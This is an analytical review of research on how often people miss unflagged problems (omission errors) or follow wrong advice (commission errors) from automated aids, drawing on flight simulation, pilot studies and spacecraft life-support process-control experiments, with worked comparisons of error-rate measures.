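# How often people miss unflagged problems and how often they follow wrong advice from automated aids

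## The two kinds of error and how their rates are measured

An automated aid is a program or instrument that monitors a situation or analyses a case for a person who still makes the decision. Examples include spell-checkers, collision warnings, alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-rays used to look for breast cancer). All of these aids are sometimes wrong, but the person can still be right because they can check the text, the road or the X-ray themselves.

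Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who researched cockpit automation in the 1990s, named two kinds of error that people make when using automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, defines both. An *omission error* happens when a person fails to notice a problem, or to act on it, because the aid did not detect it. A *commission error* happens when a person follows a wrong directive or warning, either without checking it or despite contradictory information.

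A driver makes an omission error if her navigation aid gives no instruction at the right motorway exit and she drives past the signs for it. She makes a commission error if the aid directs her into a street that has become one-way and she turns in past the no-entry sign.

The definition of a commission error covers two ways of following wrong advice. A driver who makes a wrong turn on a navigation aid's advice may never have looked at the road sign, or may have seen it and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. In the first case, the driver skipped *verification*, which is checking an aid's output against other available information. In the second, she verified but discounted what she found. A commission rate includes both cases, and an experimenter who records only the turn cannot tell them apart.

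Whether a decision counts as an error depends on what the person could have found out. Skitka told students doing a simplified flight task that their gauges were always accurate but the automated aid was not, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was clearly an error. Similarly, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave medical students a standard drug reference on screen and told them to trust it over the alerts. Doctors judging an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray have no such source they can rely on to check, so researchers have to score their decisions against information they did not have, such as a later biopsy.

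### Automation bias and complacency

Mosier and Skitka attributed both errors to one habit, automation bias. *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the aid's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in a review focused on healthcare that is also titled *Automation bias*, use the term more loosely for a tendency to over-rely on automation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same two error definitions to clinicians who take advice from AI systems.

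*Complacency* is harder to define. One workable definition is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Applying it requires a standard for how much checking is enough. A missed problem does not show that someone checked too little, because a person who checks a nearly perfect alarm at sensible intervals will also miss an occasional failure. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no general agreement on what the word means or how to measure it. They also cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that talk of complacency blames the operator when the tool is often at fault.

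Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. An observer can record and count omission and commission errors, whereas complacency is a judgement about how someone checks. A person can make either error without being complacent.

### Alerts and recommendations

Many aids have two functions. The *alert function* signals that a problem exists, and the *recommendation function* names the problem or proposes a response. The aid in Skitka's flight task had both, since its messages announced an event and directed a response. The mammogram software that Alberdi and colleagues studied is designed only to alert. It marks an area, and the doctor decides whether the area looks like cancer.

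Omission errors arise from the alert function, when the aid doesn't flag a real problem and the person misses it. Commission errors can arise from either the alert or the diagnostic function, because a person can respond to a false alarm or accept a wrong diagnosis of a real problem. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis also misses the right one, but this still counts as a commission error because the doctor followed the aid's advice.

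To describe the behaviour behind these errors, Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes *compliance*, acting as the aid directs when it gives an alert, from *reliance*, taking no precaution when the aid is silent. Either can be correct, as when a pilot obeys a true alarm. Alberdi and colleagues link these terms to Skitka's, with undue compliance leading to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Some aids display an explicit all-clear. A person who does nothing because of it is relying on the aid, so missing a problem this way is an omission error even though the aid displayed a message. Whether compliance and reliance vary independently is an empirical question.

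### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing how often the two errors occur requires knowing how often each was possible. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) classifies an aid's behaviour using signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling signals from noise. The aid can flag a real problem (a hit), fail to flag one (a miss), stay silent when there is no problem (a correct rejection) or flag a problem that isn't there (a false alarm). Each miss is an *opportunity* for an omission error, and each false alarm or wrong recommendation is an opportunity for a commission error.

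An aid's designer sets the balance between misses and false alarms by choosing the threshold. A more sensitive threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms. The yearly count of each kind of human error is its rate per opportunity multiplied by the number of opportunities. A hospital whose aid raises hundreds of false alarms and misses almost nothing may therefore see more commission errors than omission errors in a year, even if its staff are less likely to follow a false alarm than to overlook a problem the aid missed. Researchers who study human behaviour mostly want to measure the rate.

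By definition, an omission error happens because the aid did not flag a problem, but nobody can observe that cause in a single case. People also miss problems without an aid, so the *baseline* is the error rate of people who do the same task unaided. Only the part of the error rate above the baseline is evidence of the aid's influence. People with a working aid can't serve as the baseline, because a working aid lifts performance above what people manage alone. The gap between a faulty aid and a working one therefore mixes the loss of help with any added harm.

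A fair comparison also requires measuring both errors in the same people on the same task. Dixon and colleagues gave one group of students an aid that raised false alarms but never missed a failure, gave another group an aid that missed failures but never raised a false alarm, and told each group which fault to expect. That design suited their question about compliance and reliance, but it is less suited to ranking the errors, because any difference between them could reflect the two groups' different reasons to be wary. Skitka instead gave every participant who had the aid six opportunities for each error, spread over the same eight simulated flights. Lyell and colleagues put one prescribing error with no alert and one false alert in the same patient scenario, and had every participant work through other scenarios without any alerts.

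### Four measures and one invented example

Suppose 20 proofreaders each read a passage with a spell-checker on. The passage contains one misspelling that the checker leaves unmarked and one rare but correct word that it underlines. Each proofreader also reads a matched passage with the checker off. With the checker on, 15 of the 20 miss the misspelling and 7 wrongly change the correct word. With it off, 10 miss the comparable misspelling and 1 changes the comparable correct word.

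Write r1 for the error rate with the aid and r0 for the baseline.

| Measure | Formula | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | r0 | 10/20 = 50% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Raw rate | r1 | 15/20 = 75% | 7/20 = 35% |
| Excess rate | r1 − r0 | 25 points | 30 points |
| Relative risk | r1 / r0 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Share of correct decisions lost | (r1 − r0) / (1 − r0) | 50% | 32% |

In the same group of proofreaders, omission errors have the higher raw rate and the larger share of correct decisions lost, while commission errors have the higher excess rate and a much higher relative risk.

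The reversals occur because the baselines differ. Half the proofreaders would have missed the misspelling anyway, so the checker's silence could add at most 50 percentage points to the error rate, while a false underline could add up to 95. The share of correct decisions lost corrects for this by dividing the increase in the error rate by the largest increase possible. Ten proofreaders caught the misspelling without the checker and five fewer caught it with the checker on, so half the correct decisions were lost. This is a net figure, so if some proofreaders did better with the checker on, more than five must have done worse.

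Relative risk looks the most dramatic of the measures and is the least stable when baselines are small. If two proofreaders had changed the correct word unaided instead of one, the relative risk would fall from 7 to 3.5, while the excess rate would fall only from 30 points to 25. Relative risk can't be calculated when the baseline is zero.

Which of the four measures is correct depends on the question. An editor who wants to know how many of these faults will reach print needs the raw rate. Someone deciding whether a false underline does harm needs the excess rate, and a psychologist interested in how readily people give up a judgement they would have got right will prefer the share lost. Changing the measure can also reverse the ranking in real data, as it does in the prescribing experiment of Lyell and colleagues.

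### The missing baseline

Commission errors often have no baseline, although the proofreading example relies on one. Skitka points out that commission errors are logically possible only with an aid, so she could compare the aided group's omission errors with an unaided group's but could report commission errors only for the aided group.

One way around the difficulty is to count the wrong act regardless of what prompted it. In the prescribing experiment, a commission error meant leaving a safe medicine unprescribed after a false alert. Lyell and colleagues also counted how often participants left safe medicines unprescribed when no alert appeared. This second count measures something slightly different, since participants can leave a medicine unprescribed through oversight or by misreading the drug reference, without following an aid. But the subtraction needs only an estimate of how often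 the wrong act would have happened anyway.

Researchers can also ask for a decision before they show the advice. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment of this type, in which general practitioners chose drugs for clinical scenarios and the researchers looked for changes from a correct to an incorrect answer after wrong advice. Each person's first answer serves as the baseline, so the researchers don't need a second group. Dividing the number of these changes by the number of correct first answers gives the share of correct decisions lost. For the net figure, the researchers must first subtract the changes from incorrect to correct. The weakness of this method is that people who have already committed to an answer may resist wrong advice better than those who see the advice from the start.

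A missing baseline for commission errors matters more for some acts than for others. Few people press a reset button for no reason, so the raw rate of that error should be close to the excess rate. Many doctors, however, might reach a plausible but wrong diagnosis without the aid, and the raw rate would then include errors the aid did not cause.

### Counting events, counting people

Two studies can also disagree because one counts errors per event and the other counts people who err at least once. Suppose each person has six opportunities to err and the rate per event is 35%. If everyone is equally prone to err and events are independent, about 92% of people will err at least once (1 − 0.65⁶). If 35% of people err every time and the others never do, only 35% will err at least once. This percentage can also rise as the experimenter adds opportunities. Skitka gives both the average number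 of commission errors and the percentage of participants who made each number from none to six, which is the most useful form.

Scoring rules also differ. In Skitka's flight task, participants made an omission error only if they did not respond to an event at all, because even a wrong response showed that they had noticed it. Lyell and colleagues measured failures to fix the problem, so they scored an omission error unless the participant dropped the harmful medicine or corrected the order, for instance by reducing the dose.

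Five settings allow different comparisons between the two errors. In flight simulation, researchers can give the same people equal numbers of opportunities for each error, but only omission errors have an unaided baseline, so a direct ranking has to use raw rates. In process control, the supervision of industrial plant, one experiment can include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, which lets researchers compare the alert function with the recommendation function. Electronic prescribing has a baseline for both errors, so all four measures are available. In breast screening, researchers can compare decisions made with missing or false prompts with decisions on mammograms read without prompts. Experiments on diagnosis and treatment choice usually give the person a suggested answer, so they are useful for studying commission errors but reveal little about omission errors.

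## Flight simulation: students and airline pilots

Computers already did much of the work in airline cockpits when Mosier and Skitka began their experiments in the 1990s. A flight management computer calculates fuel-efficient routes, navigates, detects faults and flies the plane, so the crew spends much of its time checking what the computer does. The researchers gave students a simplified flight task with many small events, which produced usable error rates but did not show whether professionals would behave the same way. They also tested airline pilots in more realistic simulations, but each pilot encountered only a few faults.

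### Twelve faults in a hundred events

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who did not. Skitka's NASA report describes the same experiment in more detail. Each student watched a screen with four quadrants. In one, the student had to follow a drifting circular target with a joystick for the whole flight. In another, a square representing the aircraft moved across a map past red and blue triangles, which stood for waypoints (places on a route where a pilot radios in). The student pressed a red or blue button at each waypoint.

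A set of gauges was below the aid's quadrant. When a gauge's indicator entered its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. If the student did nothing, the indicator returned to normal after ten seconds. The aid's quadrant displayed a message for each event, including which button to press. Students in the other group got no messages.

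After two practice sessions with feedback, everyone flew eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The flights contained 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka spread both kinds of fault evenly over the waypoints, the single gauges and the triple gauges, so that one kind didn't fall on easier events than the other.

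Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, a raw omission error rate of 41%, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, a raw commission error rate of 65%.

Skitka is inconsistent about the first of these figures. A mean of 2.44 misses out of six means students were right 59% of the time, but her discussion gives their accuracy on these events as 65%. Aviation Today, reporting on the published article, gave an omission rate of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, which supports 59%. The magazine also gave 65% as the rate of commission errors, so the most likely explanation is that Skitka mistook the commission rate for the accuracy figure.

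### What the aid gained and lost

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than students without it, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Skitka and colleagues' abstract says that people without automation outperformed people who had a very but not perfectly reliable aid, which is true of the events the aid missed. The table breaks the totals down into average numbers of correct responses per student. Any response to an unannounced event counts as correct, as in Skitka's scoring, and a wrong directive counts as handled correctly if the student did not follow it.

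| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 (35%) | 6.01 (100%) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka does not report the unaided students' score on the six events in the third row. The 6.01 is their total minus the first two rows, with a small rounding error.

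The aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly, but it lost about two on the events it missed and about four on those where its directive was wrong, for a net gain of five. A wrong directive lost 0.65 of a correct response per event, nearly twice the 0.38 lost when an announcement was missing. A correct message added only 0.13. At these rates, the net gain would disappear if the aid failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, assuming the two faults stayed equally common and the students became no more wary.

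Skitka remarks that people performed almost exactly at the aid's level of reliability, since it was right on 88 events and they were right on 88.67. The near match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply do whatever the aid directed. They were wrong on about five of the 88 events the aid got right, and right on between five and six of the 12 it got wrong.

The aid did not free up attention for the joystick task either. The two groups tracked the target about equally well and rated the session equally difficult and effortful.

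### Does the ranking survive other measures?

Skitka reported no baseline for commission errors, but her totals imply one. The total for the unaided students is possible only if they got practically all six of the events in the third row right. Perhaps they did, or perhaps Skitka credited them with these events by default because they had no advice to follow.

In either case, a high baseline is hard to believe, because an unaided student would have had to press the same button the aid would have named, at that moment, against the evidence of the gauges or the map. The excess rate for omission errors is 38 percentage points. The excess rate for commission errors would be lower than that only if unaided students made the wrong press on more than 27% of occasions. The share of correct decisions lost would be lower for commission errors only if they did so on more than 43%. The raw rate, the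 excess rate and the share lost are therefore all higher for commission errors. Relative risk cannot be used to compare the two, because it is about 14 for omission errors but undefined for commission errors with a baseline of zero.

The scoring raises a more serious doubt. Pressing any button, even a wrong one, kept an event from being counted as an omission, so the omission rate is lower than it would be under a rule that required the right response. The unaided students, for example, got 18% of the ordinary events wrong, where only the right button counted, but missed just 3% of the six critical events, where any button counted. If the six were typical, most of the mistakes on ordinary events were wrong responses to events the students had noticed, so they would not have counted as omissions under the rule for critical events.

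A stricter rule that counted wrong responses as omissions would probably have raised the omission rate. Unaided students who noticed an event seem to have responded wrongly about one time in six. If aided students who noticed an unannounced event did the same, their omission rate would rise from 41% to about 50%, and the unaided baseline would rise from 3% to 18%. Commission errors would still be more frequent at 65%, but the gap would shrink from 25 points to 15. Comparisons with studies that require the problem to be fixed, such as Lyell and colleagues' work on prescribing, should allow for this difference.

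### Which students made the errors

Students made 3.92 commission errors on average, but they differed widely. Of the 39 students in Skitka's breakdown, one followed none of the wrong directives, two followed one, and nine followed all six. If every student had been equally likely to follow each directive, only about three would have followed all six, so some students were much more inclined than others to follow the aid. Still, the errors were widespread, as all but three students followed at least two wrong directives.

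Skitka also asked the students about the task afterwards and correlated their answers with their errors. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relation. Students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate made more omission errors (0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). So did students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints (0.44 and 0.66). Those who found the task easy made more commission errors. This is a little surprising if people follow an aid mainly because they are overwhelmed.

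The students also estimated how often the aid had failed. Those who gave higher estimates tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44, not all of them statistically significant. Skitka instead writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she finds the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But in her table, the measure is the estimated percentage of failures. Unless she reversed the scale before calculating, the negative correlations mean that students who thought the aid less reliable tended to make fewer errors, and the contradiction disappears.

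These students' good performance could explain their low opinion of the aid, so we can't conclude that distrust protected them. Skitka took the estimates after the flights, and a student who overlooked an unannounced event had no way of knowing that the aid had failed to announce it. Students who caught more of the aid's failures would therefore report more of them.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They believed it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they were just as pessimistic about its directives. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. They followed roughly two in three wrong directives while believing that the aid erred about three times as often as it really did. Telling people that an aid is unreliable may therefore not be enough to stop them from following its wrong directives, since these students already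 thought it was unreliable.

### A second crew member, prompts and training

Earlier research on groups gave reasons to doubt that an airliner's second pilot would catch what the first misses. People often put less effort into a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

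Skitka's second experiment used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. One member of each pair flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. There were four flights this time, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" attached to every directive. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told some crews that they could check directives and others that they must. They told the rest that people with automated aids tend to make omission and commission errors, and that crews could avoid these by watching the instruments and checking every directive.

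The 96 crews, counting each solo student as a crew of one, made an average of 1.85 omission errors (31% of opportunities) and 3.25 commission errors (54%). Both rates are lower than in the first experiment, but commission errors were again more common. Scores varied little enough across crews that the difference between the two error rates is unlikely to be due to chance. Half of the crews made no omission errors, and almost 80% made two or more commission errors.

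The second crew member made no detectable difference to either error. If two people each miss 31% of unannounced events and watch independently, both will miss only about 10%, so the average number of missed events would fall from 1.85 to about 0.6. An experiment with 48 crews of each kind would very likely have detected a drop that large, so the two students were evidently not checking independently. The multiplication problems may have kept the co-pilot's eyes off the instruments, and each student may have left the watching to the other or to the aid.

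The "Verify" prompt also did not help. Perhaps participants soon stopped noticing a word that appeared with every directive, especially as most directives were right.

Accounts of the effect of training conflict. In a 1998 conference abstract, the researchers reported that training about the two errors reduced omission errors. In the NASA report, Skitka found that it reduced commission errors and had no effect on omission errors. Crews who learned about both errors made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the standard training and 3.31 after being told that they must check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeat the NASA report's finding in their 2000 journal article on the experiment. The later article and the detailed figures agree, so the conference abstract is probably wrong on this point.

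The training that worked cut the commission rate from 64% to 43%, a useful reduction, but the rate was still above the 31% omission rate for the whole sample. It is less clear why the training helped with only one kind of error. One possible reason is that a wrong directive appears at a definite moment, so a student who has learned about commission errors can take it as a cue to check the gauges. An event that the aid fails to announce gives no such cue, so the student has to keep scanning, in this case while also steering with a joystick. In this training, experimenters told students about errors. Researchers in process control have tested letting people experience an aid's failures during training.

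### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students taking part for course credit have little reason to care about a missed gauge, while airline pilots have years of training in reading instruments and know what an engine fire can do. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study in which pilots who were accustomed to computerised cockpits flew simulated trips where they could miss unflagged problems or follow wrong advice. According to Aviation Today, the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

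The pilots made omission errors on an average of 55% of opportunities, across several events in which the automation failed without alerting them. Their only opportunity for a commission error was a false engine-fire warning from the system that displays engine readings and alerts the crew to faults. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that a real fire would show on five other indicators. All of the pilots shut the engine down, though Aviation Today reported "virtually all".

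In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots agreed that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had therefore made a mistake by their own standard, so scoring their response as an error does not just reflect a disagreement between pilots and researchers about good practice.

The figures of 100% and 55% rank the errors in the same order as the student experiments did. Even with a small sample, the 100% is strong evidence of how pilots respond to this particular warning. For example, if 20 pilots had taken part and all had shut the engine down, the true rate among such pilots would probably be above 86%, because a rate of 86% would produce that result only about one time in 20. The missing baseline doesn't matter much, since hardly anyone shuts down a healthy engine without a warning.

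But testing more pilots on the same false engine fire warning would not show how much the rate varies between warnings. A false warning of a fuel imbalance or an open door might have fooled far fewer people. The omission rate depends less on any one event because it averages over several, but the 55% average could include one event that nearly everybody noticed and another that nearly everybody missed. Comparing the two rates therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the events used.

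Fire warnings are also unusual because ignoring a real fire is so much worse than shutting down a healthy engine. Let *p* be the probability that the engine is on fire, *L* the harm from leaving a burning engine running and *C* the harm from shutting down a healthy one. Shutting down has the lower expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a neglected fire is 100 times as harmful as a needless shutdown, a pilot should shut down the engine as soon as the probability of fire exceeds about 1%. A warning that is usually right raises the probability well above that, so acting on it quickly can seem sensible.

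This defence works only until the pilot looks at the other indicators. Suppose a real fire shows on each of the five indicators nine times out of ten, independently. The chance that all five stay normal during a real fire is then one in 100,000, too low to justify a shutdown. So the danger of a fire might excuse a pilot who acted before there was time to check, but not one who checked and then ignored the result. The defence also gives a reason to expect less compliance with false warnings about minor faults, where a wrong shutdown or setting does as much harm as the fault.

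The pilots' own accounts of whether they checked for other signs of fire were unreliable. When they described the event afterwards, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign that had not been there. They may have glanced at an instrument and seen what they expected to see. Or they may have looked at nothing else and filled in the missing signs later, when they had to explain a shutdown they would otherwise have called unjustified. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so a pilot's account is poor evidence on whether a commission error came from skipping a check or from misreading or discounting its result. Recordings of eye movements, or of which displays a person opens, would be better evidence.

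*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots on whether a sense of responsibility protects people from errors. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the experimenters did not manage to produce that feeling in the pilots. Their instructions about accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, and the difference emerged only when they sorted pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Careful pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, so the result does not show that an airline could reduce errors by telling crews that it will hold them to account.

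### Wrong advice with an unaided comparison

Two other flight studies cover only commission errors, but unlike the fire-warning study, they include a group of pilots who faced the same decision without the automated advice.

Mosier and other colleagues published the earlier study in 1992. Crews dealt with an engine problem using either a paper checklist or an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper. The raw rate of 75% includes errors that crews also make with paper, so subtracting the 25% baseline gives an excess rate of 50 percentage points. The share of correct decisions lost is two thirds, since 75% of the paper crews avoided the error and only 25% of the others did. That share is about the same as the students' commission rate, but the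 agreement is weak evidence. Four crews per group could produce these percentages, and the study, like the fire-warning study, depends on a single emergency.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots handled ice building up on the aircraft. Some pilots had an aid that described the icing condition, some had an aid that told them what to do about it, and others had no aid. Accurate information helped pilots handle the ice better. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots without an aid, and the loss was larger with the aid that told them what to do.

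## Process control: missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in one experiment

Chemical plants and power stations are mostly automated, and their operators step in when something breaks. A diagnostic aid can fail these operators by missing a fault or by naming the wrong cause. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment on both failures by psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They also tested a kind of training that the flight researchers had not tried, in which people experience an aid's failures in practice instead of only hearing about them.

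### A life-support system with hidden gauges

The experiment used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set ranges. They run automatically until a part fails, for instance when a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. The operator then has to notice the fault, work out its cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is complete the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand.

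An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) supports all of this. When it detects a fault, an alarm comes on and AFIRA displays a diagnosis with a list of actions. The operator clicks an icon to acknowledge the alarm, then carries out the actions. AFIRA has an alert function and a recommendation function, and either can fail without the other. If it misses a fault, no alarm comes on and the display looks the same as when there is no fault. If it misdiagnoses a fault, the alarm is correct but the suggested repair is wrong.

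An operator can catch both failures only by opening the right displays. The tank levels, the gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes each appear after a mouse click and disappear ten seconds later. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each person opened and when. The study of pilots and the false fire warning had no such record. Operators in AutoCAMS also have two side tasks, which are to write down a reading every minute and to click on a connection symbol that appears at unpredictable times.

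### Fourteen faults, three failures by the aid

Twenty-four engineering students first practised finding and repairing faults without AFIRA in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. This training included ten faults. AFIRA handled all ten correctly for half the students and missed two for the other half. The experimenters had everyone record each fault and gave feedback afterwards, so the second group knew that the aid had missed some.

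The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA missed the 10th and the 13th, misdiagnosed the 14th and handled the rest correctly. Students made an omission error if they did not click the alarm icon before a reading passed the outer limit of its range. They made a commission error if they ordered the wrong repair that AFIRA suggested.

Bahner and colleagues excluded one student who had not followed the procedure. They give percentages without head counts, but the groups were so small that the counts are easy to work out. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with each count.

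| Failure by the aid | Students | Error rate | Likely count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First miss | Only warned | 80% | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| First miss | Met misses in training | 18.2% | 2 of 11 | 2–52% |
| Second miss | Only warned | 22.2% | 2 of 9 | 3–60% |
| Second miss | Met misses in training | 18.2% | 2 of 11 | 2–52% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Both groups | 74% | 17 of 23 | 52–90% |

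Although 23 students took part, the counts add up to only 21 at the first miss and 20 at the second, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. The groups are so small that one student changes a group's rate by about ten percentage points. Even so, the difference between the two groups at the first miss is hard to attribute to chance, because a difference that large in that direction would arise less than one time in 100 if the training had no effect.

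### The ratio changed within one task

Students who had only heard a warning made the two errors about equally often at first. Of these students, 80% missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce (an omission error), and about 74% followed its wrong diagnosis (a commission error). Among students who had seen the aid miss faults in training, commission errors were four times as common as omission errors. By the second unannounced fault, the warned students had also experienced one, and their omission rate had fallen to 22%, less than a third of the commission rate, although the task, the workload and the aid were the same.

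The second unannounced fault may have been easier to notice. But the students who had experienced misses in training overlooked both faults equally often, which is some evidence against that explanation, though 11 students are too few to settle it.

Pooling all the opportunities gives 14 omission errors in 41, or 34%, against 74% for commission errors. The higher rate for commission errors agrees with the flight results, but the pooled figures mostly compare a familiar failure with a new one. In 31 of the 41 opportunities for an omission error, the student had already met a miss, in training or in the test, while nobody had seen AFIRA misdiagnose a fault before the 14th. When both failures were new, the rates were 80% for omission errors and 74% for commission errors, a difference of less than one student out of 10.

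By the 14th fault every student had faced at least two misses, and about half had faced four. Commission errors, in which a student followed the wrong diagnosis, were split almost equally between those who had faced four misses and those who had faced fewer. If a miss made people wary of the aid as a whole, we would expect the students who had faced more misses to make fewer of these errors.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the Berlin group that found the reverse pattern. The aid gave some students false diagnoses during training. These students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was on. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed but still trust the other one. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function,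 which fits both experiments.

They also conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, partly because students who made one error were no more likely to make the other. But only six students avoided the commission error, so the comparison could have detected only a very strong link. In Skitka's flight task, students who believed the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, so some people may well be prone to both. The separate effects of training are better evidence that the errors have different causes.

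### What the students opened

More frequent checking, recorded in the click log, may explain the effect of training on omission errors. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when AFIRA indicated no problem, students who had experienced misses in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Yet students who caught the first miss had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. The number of clicks may be too crude a measure, since catching an unannounced fault depends on opening the right reading at the right time. The sample may also have been too small to show a difference.

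Checking predicted commission errors much better. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings relevant to testing AFIRA's diagnosis and calculated what share of them a student opened before ordering the repair. Over the first nine faults, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings. Those who later rejected it had opened 89%. (Weighting these figures by 17 students and 6 gives 59%, close to the reported average of 60%, so the head counts are probably right.)

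These data come from before the wrong diagnosis appeared, so the error cannot have caused the difference. But students who understand the system better may both check more and diagnose better, in which case making people open more displays would help less than the figures suggest. About a fifth of the students who followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis, three or four people, had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

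### Commission rates from 5% to 74%

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two further experiments with AutoCAMS. The first had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault without AFIRA, a condition that Bahner and colleagues did not include. The second group received AFIRA's diagnosis, and the third received the diagnosis and a list of actions. For the fourth, AFIRA also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a wrong one.

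Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed it. Only one of the 14 students without the aid got the same fault wrong.

| Measure | Commission errors |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/14 = 7% |
| Raw rate | 18/42 = 43% |
| Excess rate | 36 points |
| Relative risk | 6 |
| Share of correct decisions lost | 38% |

A baseline of one student in 14 is uncertain, but the routine faults provide a check on it. Over the three blocks in which the other students had the aid, the unaided students misdiagnosed about 9% of these faults, while the aided students diagnosed nearly all of them correctly. A correct diagnosis by AFIRA therefore raised the expected number of correct repairs by about 0.09, and a wrong one reduced it by about 0.36. At these rates, the aid would stop improving accuracy if about one in five of its diagnoses were wrong, though it would still save time. That threshold is close to the break-even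 point in Skitka's flight task.

Omission errors have no such baseline, because even the students without AFIRA had a general alarm that signaled when a fault was present. So the excess rates can't settle which type of error ranks higher either. Subtracting 9% from the 74% in the 2008 experiment gives an excess of 65 points for commission errors. The omission rate at the first miss was 80%, so its excess would be smaller than that only if unaided operators overlooked more than 15% of unannounced faults. They might, since students who had learned to expect misses still overlooked 18%.

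The three versions of the aid produced similar numbers of commission errors: 6 of 14 students with the diagnosis alone, 7 with the list of actions and 5 with automatic repair. Wrong advice harmed the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots more when the aid told them what to do. With only 14 students in each group, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Students with automatic repair accepted correct diagnoses sooner, after 21 seconds on average instead of 28. They also tended to skip the most laborious part of checking, which was adjusting the system and watching how it responded.

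Manzey and colleagues' second experiment varied what students experienced before the critical failure. All 88 students used the version with automatic repair. They received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and half also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The next table shows the results alongside those of the other AutoCAMS studies. These include a companion study of 24 people that the Berlin group also published in 2008, for which Manzey and colleagues report a commission rate of 21%.

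| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Companion study | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Second experiment, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Second experiment, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 (5%) |

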